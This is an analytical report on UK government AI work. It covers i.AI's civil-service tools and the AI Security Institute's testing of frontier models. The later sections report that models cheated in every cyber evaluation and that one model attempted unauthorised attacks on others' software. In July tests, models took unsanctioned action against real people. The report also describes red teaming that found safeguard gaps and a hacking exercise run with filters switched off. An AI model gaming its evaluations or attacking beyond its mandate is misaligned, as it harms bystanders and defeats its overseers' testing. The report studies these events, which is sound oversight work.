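Redbox was a chat assistant for civil servants, named after the red briefcases in which ministers carry their papers. Officials could upload documents and ask for a summary, a briefing or a draft email without putting government papers into a public chatbot. The Cabinet Office aimed to eventually give it to every civil servant, according to BBC News' *AI chatbot for civil servants moves a step closer*.

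There is little published evidence on the quality of i.AI's tools. In an outside test in July 2024 for Global Government Forum's *Digital Leaders Study 2024* (2024), Redbox summarised ten transcripts, and the testers found the summaries generally good, with some poorer ones. i.AI's list of publications up to June 2026 has five evaluations, four of Consult and one of Extract. It has none of Redbox, only a post on lessons learned, although Redbox had far more users than the other tools.

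More than 6,000 people used the tool and held 150,000 chats, according to i.AI's project list, *Building better government*. That is an average of about 25 chats per person over the tool's life, so many of them probably used it only occasionally.

i.AI announced in October 2025 that it would close Redbox, and retired the code that December. By then departments had access to commercial assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. The government had already bought Microsoft packages that included similar tools, as Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* reported, so running Redbox as well meant paying twice for much the same thing. Its developers moved to other i.AI tools and to GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for the public.

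Building Redbox was still a reasonable decision in 2023, when officials had few secure alternatives, and part of it survived. In 2024 the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) set up its own copy in one month, using i.AI's code and a seconded member of staff. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the department then spent two years adapting the tool for sensitive documents. Users of the renamed DBT Assist choose from tools for particular jobs, such as checking a paper before it goes to a minister. The paper concludes that the most general AI tools are not the most valuable in government. Redbox, a general tool, was easy to replace with a commercial product.

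### Caddy

Citizens Advice is a charity that gives free advice on problems such as debt and benefits. Caddy helped its advisers find information in reliable sources while they dealt with a client, and a supervisor checked each answer it drafted.

In a pilot lasting four to six weeks in six local offices, supervisors approved 80 per cent of the answers, but they had to read every answer to find the 20 per cent that still needed work. Stanford Law School reports that response times fell from ten minutes to four, and calls this a 50 per cent drop, although it is 60 per cent. If the four minutes leave out the supervisors' time, the real time saving was smaller.

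i.AI planned to try Caddy in several departments, as UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reported, but DSIT closed it with the other pilots. The minister's explanation fits Caddy less well than Redbox, because an ordinary office assistant doesn't come with a supervisor's check or a charity's own guidance built in. Since Caddy's first users worked for a charity, perhaps no department had much reason to defend it.

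### Consult

Departments run about 600 public consultations a year, some of which receive over 100,000 responses. Officials or consultants usually read a sample, agree on a list of themes, and then note which themes each response contains. i.AI estimates that central government receives about 23 million answers to individual questions each year, and that sorting them takes 75,000 working days and costs around £20 million.

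*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how Consult sorts answers by theme in two steps. It first looks for themes in all the answers to a question, and officials can merge, split or rename the themes it suggests. A large language model then assigns one or more of the agreed themes to each answer. Officials see the answer beside a list of tick boxes and correct the model's choice if necessary.

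The first live test used a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures in early 2025. Six officials checked Consult's work, and the evaluators scored it with a measure called F1. This combines precision, the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted, with recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found:

F1 = 2 ÷ (1/recall + 1/precision)

If a reviewer finds themes A and C in an answer and Consult marks only A, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67. Consult's average F1 in Scotland was 0.76. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same themes only 62 per cent of the time, so Consult was close to the level of agreement between people.

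Later tests were larger, and reviewers left more of Consult's work alone.

| Consultation | Responses | Left unchanged by reviewers | Time to check one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government, cosmetic procedures | Over 2,000 | 60% | 23 seconds (median) |
| Independent Water Commission | Over 50,000 | 64–69% | Not given |
| Department for Work and Pensions, disability benefits | Over 85,000 | 73% | 19 seconds |

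These figures probably overstate Consult's performance a little. In Scotland, reviewers saw its choices before making their own, and someone who spends 23 seconds on an answer may leave a doubtful choice unchanged. Consult was also poor at noticing when the list of themes was incomplete. It used the label "Other" 47 times, whereas reviewers used it 793 times, though they applied some of those labels by mistake or to comments that were merely negative.

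Makinson and colleagues found that reviewers' changes had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which matters more to policy than exact counts. On most questions, themes moved by less than one place on average. But on the question they used as an example, the top two themes swapped places. Consult counted 318 answers for one and 277 for the other, while the reviewers' totals were 250 and 329.

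The officials found the ticking easy but were exhausted by agreeing on the themes. They went through several rounds with an i.AI engineer, found each as hard as the last, and worried that they could not correct a theme afterwards. Makinson and colleagues concluded that this stage "would not scale well". The officials later decided they should have trusted the original themes more.

The savings depend heavily on how much people check. The government expected Consult to reduce staffing costs by as much as £20 million, which is the whole estimated cost of the work, so only a tool that needed no staff could save that much. At the median of 23 seconds each, checking 23 million answers would take about 20,000 working days, more than a quarter of the time the work takes now. The actual time would be higher because long answers pull the average above the median.

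That helps explain the government's plan to use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response. Officials would instead check the themes and the sorting through a dashboard, according to a UK government press release. The Scottish reviewers also wanted to check fewer answers but were uneasy about trusting unchecked results. In 18 sessions run with Nesta, a British innovation charity, 144 members of the public strongly supported Consult and welcomed its human oversight. They might be less keen on a version with fewer checks.

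Consult may help little with small consultations. DSIT found themes faster when it used the software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, but officials still had to read every response to write the report.

According to the UK government's digital roadmap, Consult had supported 38 live consultations across 10 departments by late 2026 and saved "millions of pounds". i.AI's earlier project list put the saving from 26 consultations at just over half a million pounds. For the total to reach even £2 million, the other 12 would have had to save about £125,000 each. But analysing a consultation by the old method costs at most £100,000, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a page on the government's AI Knowledge Hub. Either the later consultations were exceptionally large, or the two totals count savings differently.

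The same page repeats an early estimate that Consult is 400 times cheaper than existing methods. That would reduce a £100,000 job to £250, less than one official costs for a day, so the estimate can hardly include the reviewers' time. Consult is closed to new consultations while i.AI tests it on a few live ones. The government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027.

### Extract

Councils in England hold many planning records only on paper or as scans. Extract handles three kinds: conservation areas, which protect the character of a neighbourhood; Article 4 directions, which withdraw some of the automatic rights to alter or develop property; and tree preservation orders. To make a digital record by hand, an officer finds the map in the document, lines it up with a modern one, traces the protected area and types in the details. Extract follows the same steps and gives the officer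 a draft to correct.

i.AI built the test before it had a finished tool. Its engineers paired old planning documents with correct digital versions and checked each change to the software against them. The set had to include awkward cases but stay small enough for quick work, according to MHCLG Digital's *Extract* (2025). i.AI also did user research with more than 30 planning authorities over six months.

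i.AI's *Extract evaluation*, published in May 2026, compared the tool's drafts with 413 records that councils had already made. A draft of a conservation area or an Article 4 direction counted as good if it overlapped the council's record by at least 80 per cent. For a tree order, at least 80 per cent of the trees and wooded zones had to be close to the right place, which for a single tree meant within ten metres.

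i.AI estimated that 81 to 89 per cent of conservation areas would meet this standard, but only 40 to 58 per cent of Article 4 directions and 58 to 72 per cent of tree orders. Conservation area documents tend to be newer, and their maps are easier to match. Older maps, especially of open land, may show few landmarks or a place that has since changed. Extract did better than people at dull work such as copying dates. It recorded the date a tree order was made correctly in 93 per cent of cases, against 66 per cent in the councils' own records, which often left the date blank.

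i.AI opened Extract to every council in England in May 2026 and planned to publish its code by the end of the year.

### What Extract's time saving is worth

In 2025 the government reported that Extract could complete a task in under a minute that had taken one to two hours by hand. The 2026 evaluation gives a more careful estimate because it includes officers' checking time as well as the software's running time. It estimates that a council with about 600 documents would need 515 hours to digitise them by hand and 260 hours with Extract.

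i.AI's figures for consultations give a rate for converting hours into money. If 75,000 working days cost £20 million, a day costs about £267, or roughly £36 an hour over a 7.4-hour day. Planning officers may cost more or less than that, but the rate is close enough to compare the cases.

| Assumption | Hours saved | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Extract finishes every record in one minute | 505 | £18,180 |
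| Every draft is good, and checking it leaves a saving of 75% | 386 | £13,900 |
| About a third of drafts are poor, and officers redo them from scratch | 255 | £9,180 |
| As above, but the council uses Extract for only half its documents | 128 | £4,600 |

The saving falls by half after counting the checks and the poor drafts, and by half again if use also halves. The third row is i.AI's overall estimate. It may be slightly too low, since officers can usually reuse part of a poor draft. It could also be too high, because i.AI tested Extract on records that councils had already digitised, and the remaining records may be harder to process. i.AI has low confidence in the estimate, which is based on a few users in test conditions.

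Even the £9,180 is a cash saving only if the council cuts its spending on staff or contractors. Otherwise, officers gain about 35 working days for other work. In May 2026 the National Audit Office warned audit committees that time saved on single tasks does not automatically become a saving for the organisation, according to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*.

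i.AI estimates that there are 190,000 to 240,000 such documents nationally, of which councils have put 20 to 25 per cent on the national planning data platform. At the same saving per record, digitising the rest with Extract would make a one-off saving of very roughly £2.5 million, about an eighth of what i.AI expected to spend on all its work in a year. The stronger argument for Extract is what people could do with the records. MHCLG Digital expects better data to help people find suitable sites and submit more accurate applications, with fewer delays (*Extract is here*, 2026). These benefits could be worth far more than the officers' time, but the evaluation did not measure them.

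### What auditors and MPs found

The National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023, before i.AI had done much. It found that 37 per cent were already using AI and 70 per cent were testing it or planning to use it. Almost three-quarters thought it very important for the centre of government to help them share what they learned. The auditors found no systematic way of spreading those lessons.

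According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the Public Accounts Committee concluded in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that DSIT still had no systematic way to bring together lessons from pilots, and that there were few examples of successful adoption at scale.

In May 2025 i.AI launched the AI Knowledge Hub, a website with examples, prompts and advice from government projects. It had over 100,000 page views between November 2025 and March 2026, though page views don't measure whether anyone avoided repeating a failed project. TechMarketView's *Government AI response* (2025) found encouraging commitments in the government's formal reply to MPs of June 2025, but little fundamental change in approach. By May 2026 DSIT had postponed several of those commitments. It moved work on measuring the cost of outdated systems from January to autumn, and better routes for buying AI from January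 to September, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The department blamed reorganisation and a lack of staff, among other things.

Consult is an example of duplicated work. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation* describes a similar tool that the department, which runs about 55 consultations a year, built with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. Both tools find themes and assign them to responses under human supervision. Two teams may learn more than one at the experimental stage, but each tool needs its own testing and maintenance.

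GDS largely accepted the criticism in June 2026. Its *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) concluded that departments could run good pilots but that expanding them was slow and expensive. Teams kept meeting the same obstacles, such as poor data, purchasing rules and difficulty proving value early. Departments had also repeatedly done similar work in parallel. In response, GDS chose to concentrate on fewer, larger projects, including a national AI tutoring programme, and to deal with shared obstacles once.

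This should reduce duplication, but it gives up some of the protection of a portfolio. i.AI could close Redbox with little fuss because it was one tool among many. A minister who has announced a national programme will find it harder to admit that it isn't working. Having fewer projects will also not be enough if officials lack the skills to use the tools. According to City AM's *MPs urge Whitehall to prioritise AI training as digital gap widens*, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, warned in a later report that buying AI platforms does not make civil servants "magically more productive".

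### How far i.AI works like a digital service team

i.AI follows most of the digital service playbook. It hires outsiders, puts engineers and designers in the same team, and shows rough versions to users early. It also works in public. It released the code for Consult and for Minute, a note-taking tool that 400 people tried in 22 councils, and it published test results that included its tools' failures. Liam Wilkinson, its head of AI incubation, invited Californian officials in November 2025 to "steal our code with pride", according to the California Department of Technology's *The United Kingdom is Building AI for the Public Good* (2026).

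AI made several of these habits harder to follow. A digital service team can fix a broken form and expect it to stay fixed, because the same entry gives the same result, but Extract can produce a good draft of a document one day and a poor one the next. When i.AI ran it three times on its test documents, 64 per cent got a good draft every time, 22 per cent got a poor one every time and 14 per cent varied. A user who tries the tool once may get the wrong impression of it, and the team has to measure success rates over hundreds of documents to tell whether a change has helped.

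Some tasks also have no correct answer to test against. Two careful officials often disagree about the themes in a consultation response, so i.AI had to measure how much people agreed with one another before it could judge Consult fairly. That takes more staff time than a typical usability test, such as GDS watching whether someone managed to register to vote.

The playbook calls for releasing early, which relies on users noticing mistakes. People filling in a form usually know when it has failed, but they may not notice an error in a plausible summary. So i.AI put human checks into its tools, and those checks take up much of the time that the tools save. GDS had not made its standard page designs for chat or for answers that appear word by word, so the DBT team had to create its own patterns, including citations that take users to the exact page of a source.

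Digital service teams had always bought some of their technology, but i.AI depends on companies that can also sell a finished product to its users. Consult, Parlex and a legal search tool called Lex ran on OpenAI's models, and Redbox used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*, an article about a freedom of information request preserved by News Sniffer. In 2012 departments could not buy a ready-made GOV.UK, but by 2025 they could buy most of what Redbox did from a company whose software was already on their computers. Sorting consultation responses and redrawing old planning maps are narrower jobs with fewer buyers, which probably helped Consult and Extract survive.

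## Testing companies' models: the AI Safety Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot fix the models it tests or require companies to give it access, whereas i.AI's engineers could change Extract's software when it misread an old planning map. Even so, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in October 2024, gives the fullest description of its method. Models have improved a great deal since then and AISI may have changed some details, but a pre-deployment test still requires much the same steps.

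### Agreeing terms with the developer

AISI needs the developer's consent before it tests a model. GDS also needed the cooperation of the department whose service it wanted to rebuild. But GDS and the department were part of the same government, so a minister such as Francis Maude could settle an argument between them, whereas nobody has that authority over both AISI and OpenAI.

AISI and the company have to agree which version of the model AISI will get, for how long, and who may see the results. AISI also wants a guarantee that the company will not log what AISI's testers type, because the company could use the logs to train its next model to do well on AISI's questions. AISI keeps its full method private for the same reason. techUK (2024), which represents British technology companies, told its members that this was to prevent manipulation. GDS, by contrast, published the standard that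 departments' services would have to meet.

AISI chooses which models to ask for, concentrating on those likely to match or beat the best existing ones. Because it has to choose before seeing a model, it has taken the computing power used in training as a rough guide. It admits that this could miss a smaller model that is dangerous in some other way.

An unreleased model is also a trade secret. Only named staff can join each AISI group that handles sensitive material, and AISI uses one code name for the company and another for the exercise. Testers may not be able to tell a colleague whose model they are testing, whereas GDS developers could blog about a half-finished page.

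### Getting a usable version of the model

To test what a model can do without its safeguards, AISI asks for both the version that the public will get and a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse requests. It also wants to be able to switch the model's filters on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples).

Testers then have to draw out the model's best performance, a process they call elicitation. Clearer instructions can raise a score, and so can a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. A dangerous model with a poor scaffold may look harmless. In 2024 AISI thought it was still far from finding the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model. Testers can also overestimate a model by tuning their set-up on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning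 and scoring.

AISI needs help from a developer's staff to test its model. It asks for regular discussions with the staff who have tested the model, and for their results, so that it can check its own against them. But The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models. AISI's testers mostly have to judge a model by its behaviour, whereas the engineers who repaired HealthCare.gov could read the site's code.

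### Computing power

A digital service team can rent web servers as it needs them, but for AISI, computing power affects test results. Companies measure a model's work in tokens, fragments of text that average somewhat less than a word. A model that can use more tokens on a task can try more approaches and recover from more mistakes, and AISI has found that raising the usual cap changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. A test with a low cap can therefore be falsely reassuring. In the spring of 2026, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for its easier hacking tasks, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for a simulated attack on a whole network.

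These runs are not very expensive. In one recent test, the median run cost $168 at public prices. At that price, twelve runs would cost about $2,000, little more than a week's pay for AISI's most junior researchers. The test took five months to prepare.

AISI also needs its own machines to host simulated networks and to study models that it can download. In its first few months, the Taskforce helped to establish Britain's fastest supercomputer, according to AISI, and the institute has priority on publicly funded computers. To economise, staff also released a free tool, optstop, that ends a test early if the estimate is already precise and continues if it is still uncertain.

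### Building the tests before the model arrives

GDS learned what to build by watching people use a service, but AISI can't watch someone planning an attack. Its staff instead begin with a risk model, which sets out who might cause harm, what that person lacks and what an AI model could supply. They then write tasks that stand in for the harmful steps, because trying the real ones would be dangerous, and ask specialists whether the substitutes measure the right thing. If the concern is an amateur, the prompts should sound like an amateur's, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations between amateurs and AI systems. Some of this work depends on secret information about threats, which a government body can get more easily than a university.

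| Kind of test | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | The model answers written questions, and a second model marks the answers against experts' guidance | Unlike real use |
| Agent tasks | The model uses software tools to reach a goal that a computer can check | The score depends on the scaffold and token budget |
| Expert red teaming | Specialists probe the model's knowledge or safeguards | Slow, and usually only one attempt at each scenario |
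| Human uplift studies | People attempt a task with and without the model's help | Slow, and the task itself has to be harmless |

AISI tries to finish designing its tests before it has the model. Staff write down the method, comparisons and scoring, and even draft the report, and research directors and outside advisers review all this in advance. Scientists call this preregistration. Only the final tuning of prompts and tools has to wait for the model. This approach is nearly the opposite of releasing a rough version and improving it, but AISI has good reason, since it may have the model for only a few days and cannot ask for more time.

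### Running them in the time available

In 2024 AISI was trying out three tiers of testing. The first used automated tests and took one to two weeks, including checks and the report. If the results were surprising, a second tier added hand-tuned set-ups and some expert red teaming, which took another week or two. The third involved full expert red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, and could take several weeks.

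A model that caused concern at every tier could therefore need well over a month of testing, but the developer sets the release date. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November. AISI ran its hardest network test on the model 12 times, and the median run took 15.4 hours. The runs would have taken more than a week one after another, so AISI must have done several at once. AISI can also save time by doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" version, though in 2024 it had no settled way to decide whether the proxy was similar enough to the final model.

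In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached an answer as well as whether it did. No one can closely read the whole record of a long run, so staff have built tools to help. In October they released Transect, which picks out the parts of a model's work that deserve a careful look.

### Reporting to the developer and the public

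AISI aims to give the developer its findings before a model's release, and the company decides what to do about them. Xander Davies of the red team told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and then report back. His team has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested.

Companies publish some of AISI's results themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model to describe its testing, has sections on two sets of AISI evaluations. One concerns whether the model behaves as its makers intend, and the other how well people can monitor it. OpenAI controls the document, so readers see AISI's findings in the context OpenAI chose.

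AISI also publishes its own reports, some of them quickly. Its findings on Claude Mythos Preview came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. But it shares much of its research only with companies and parts of government. From the start it planned to publish selected results and leave out anything proprietary, sensitive or relevant to national security. It also declines to certify models as safe, because it considers the science too young. If AISI has published nothing about a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it found no problem, found one and kept it private, or never had access.

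### "Now we ship"

Hogarth's fourth progress report, in May 2024, had two parts. The first described the team the unit had built, and the second began "and now we ship". He argued that government could keep pace with AI only if it could "ship fast and iterate", and he announced three "products": government safety testing, software called Inspect, and an international scientific report on AI risk, for which AISI provided the secretariat.

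"Product" is a poor word for AISI's testing. A product has users who choose it, and its maker can improve it after release. One set of results that AISI published came from testing models that were already public. Even basic tricks could get past the models' safeguards, and AISI could do nothing about that except tell people. The best models at the time could barely finish beginner-level hacking tasks, and those scores are now out of date.

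Inspect is a free software library for writing and running evaluations. A test written in it has three main parts. A dataset holds the tasks, usually with the correct answers. A "solver" controls how the model works on each task, for instance whether it can use tools or try again. A "scorer" marks the result, either by comparing it with the answer or by asking another model to grade it. Because these parts are separate, a tester can run the same tasks on a rival company's model by naming a different model, or change only the solver to measure how much a better one improves the results. Without a shared method like this, a difference between two companies' scores might reflect only how each company ran the test.

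AISI has kept adding to Inspect. Inspect Evals, released in November 2024, provides dozens of ready-made tests. A toolkit for isolating AI agents from other computers followed in August 2025, and Inspect Scout, which searches the records of test runs, was available by February 2026. In June 2026 AISI published parts of its wider research software as an "Engineering Playbook". Most of the digital service playbook applies to Inspect, because its users are researchers who can read the code, report problems and suggest fixes. AISI can be open about the tool while keeping its most sensitive test questions secret.

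Hogarth wrote that he was not sure how common it was for governments to release open-source software. GDS, in the same government, had been doing so for more than a decade. The remark suggests that AISI took the practice from the technology industry rather than from GDS, though Hogarth may simply have been modest.

### Claude Mythos Preview

AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, first with questions in a chat window, then with "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text on a target computer. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026 Anthropic's model could complete the hardest, expert-level tasks 73 per cent of the time. No model could complete them before April 2025.

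Each task tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion takes dozens of connected steps. AISI had therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack safely. "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network and needs 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Counting steps was sensible, because a test that recorded only success or failure would have shown no progress until a model finished.

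AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. The range had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the result provided little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

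The AI Security Institute repeated the exercise in May with a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the true success rates are wide, at about 26 to 88 per cent for The Last Ones and 7 to 65 per cent for Cooling Tower. Chance could easily explain the improvement on The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result is firmer evidence of progress, since no model had finished it before.

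### Zero Energy

AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between strong models. It spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the range's security. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The model had to gain administrator control of the research systems.

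| Range | Model | Complete solutions | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
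| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. With 12 successes out of 12, a 95 per cent range puts the true success rate above about 74 per cent, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives the time as just over five hours, but that was the fastest run. The median was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours at $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

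AISI was surprised by both the score and the models' methods. To solve the range, they did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and the network was small, with no security team watching it. Some protections were switched off, and the software had not been updated for months. A set-up mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it did not give them login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that the next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

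AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair judgement of the models' skill, which a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could increase, but it would be wrong as a prediction about a real company with cloud services and staff monitoring for attacks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

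The time Zero Energy took to build is also a problem for AISI, which had expected no public model to finish the range in 2026. A model finished it the first time it was used. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, to GPT-6.2 Astra in only about four months. An evaluation loses most of its value for comparing new models once they all pass it, whereas a web page that works today will probably still work next year. AISI can iterate on its tests as GDS did on its services, but at the 2026 pace of model development it has to start building the next test before it has used the last one.

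Some evaluations look at what a model does without instructions. In September 2026 AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had reason to look for this because models had taken unsanctioned action against real people during its own cyber tests that July (AISI, 2026).

### Access by consent, 2023 and 2024

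The testing depends on companies agreeing to it. When Rishi Sunak announced a promise of access in June 2023, the details were left open, and officials and companies were still arguing about them that autumn. The government wanted to look inside the models, but the companies were reluctant to hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy could run it. At the Bletchley summit in November, the leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing, again without any legal obligation.

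AISI kept its testing methods secret, and early in 2024 the companies wanted to know what the tests would involve and how long they would take. Press reports that spring suggested that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given AISI anything like the early access ministers had described. Some companies also objected to repeating the tests for every government that asked. Hogarth wrote in May 2024 that AISI had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the companies, but he did not name the model or the companies.

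In its October 2024 account of its method, AISI was still asking for things such as helpful-only models, fine-tuning access, more time and a promise that companies would not log its tests. Its joint evaluations with the US centre that November and December partly addressed the complaint about repetition, since Anthropic and OpenAI could deal with two governments at once. The American partnership probably made it easier for AISI to arrange pre-deployment testing, but it became clear in 2026 that Washington could also make it harder.

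### Mythos 5.1 and the White House

In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for testing. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a limited set of approved organisations that did not include AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, drawing on the Financial Times, describes it as the first Anthropic model that AISI did not get to test before release. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. OpenAI, however, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time.

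Three weeks later the difficulty had spread. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. The aim was to make American systems secure before partners saw the models. A senior American official explained that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

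It is unclear how new the policy was. AISI's earlier tests could have taken place under a rule that America tests first, if the Americans had finished in time. But Business Standard, carrying Bloomberg's report, calls it a change of policy. Earlier in the year, the US government had already stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreigners. The timing was bad for the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week proposing a leading international role for AISI.

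AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave its account to Parliament in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to The Indian Express, AISI reported that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. If so, Anthropic had not singled AISI out, and AISI lacked the model because it was outside the United States, not because of the quality of its testing or its relations with the company. Anthropic gave no public reason beyond saying that it was working with the US government to widen access.

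In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited conversations with the Americans but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The White House request had named two other companies, not Google, so testing Gemini alone would not have shown that the problem was over. The November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence, at least for OpenAI. Anthropic's position is less clear, because Narayan did not list all the models and by 1 December AISI had published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models.

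When a company or its government refuses access, AISI can still test a public model after release, though with the safeguards in place. It can also download open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights, without anyone's permission. In July 2026 AISI and the US centre jointly assessed one of these, Kimi K3. That summer AISI estimated that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. So without any cooperation, AISI would still learn roughly what frontier models could do, about half a year late. That would be too late to warn anyone before release, and neither method works for a model like Mythos 5.1, which only selected American organisations could use.

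### Who the user is

Digital service teams settle many arguments by asking what the user needs. i.AI can ask an official who has 2,000 consultation responses to read. AISI has at least three possible users, and each would want something different from it.

If the user is the company, AISI should test as early as possible, report privately and in detail, and judge itself by the faults that developers fix. The red team already largely works this way, and developers welcome AISI because it is useful to them. But a developer has little need for a comparison with its rivals, and even less for advice not to release its model. Treating the company as the user would also support the criticism that AISI is a taxpayer-funded helper.

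AISI's stated mission, to equip governments with an empirical understanding of advanced AI, suggests that it mainly serves ministers. Ministers need answers to broad questions, such as how soon models will be able to do something dangerous, and they need them when a decision is due, which may not be when a model comes out. To serve them, AISI would put more effort into trends across many models and less into any single release. In November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. It also told him that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter.

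A minister may have other uses for the institute, too. On the same day, Burnham offered the institute's expertise to AI companies and other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A government that presents AISI as a national asset has a reason to avoid a public quarrel about access, and in September British officials played down the American request.

If the user is the public, AISI should publish by default, name the models and say promptly when a company has refused to provide one. It does some of this, and the Zero Energy report disclosed its own set-up error. AISI could not publish everything, because details of a successful attack would help attackers. A summary of results would avoid that danger, but a company that disliked the summary could still decline the next test.

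The company can withhold its next model from AISI and the minister can cut AISI's budget, but the public has no comparable leverage over it. When the three want different things, AISI can therefore keep the public waiting most easily. Few people outside government and Anthropic would have known in September that AISI had not seen Mythos 5.1 if the Financial Times had not reported it and MPs had not taken an interest.

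## Working fast and openly when a test can cause harm

Publishing a test result can annoy the company that supplied the model or help an attacker, and running the test can also do damage. GDS and USDS seldom faced these problems, so a unit like AISI has to be more careful than they were about releasing early and working in public.

Working fast and openly suits a website because mistakes there do little harm and are easy to reverse. A visitor who found a broken page on the early GOV.UK lost a few minutes and could still use the old government sites. If a team blogged that a form confused people, hardly anyone could use that information to do harm.

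An AI agent under test chooses its own actions, often for many hours. In a cyber test, it tries to break into a computer system, and the testers have usually removed the safeguards that would make it refuse. If it can reach the internet, a mistake may harm people who never agreed to take part, and the testers may be unable to undo the damage.

### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times, with seven models, to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, each agent worked on a virtual machine that isolated it from AISI's other systems. But AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity.

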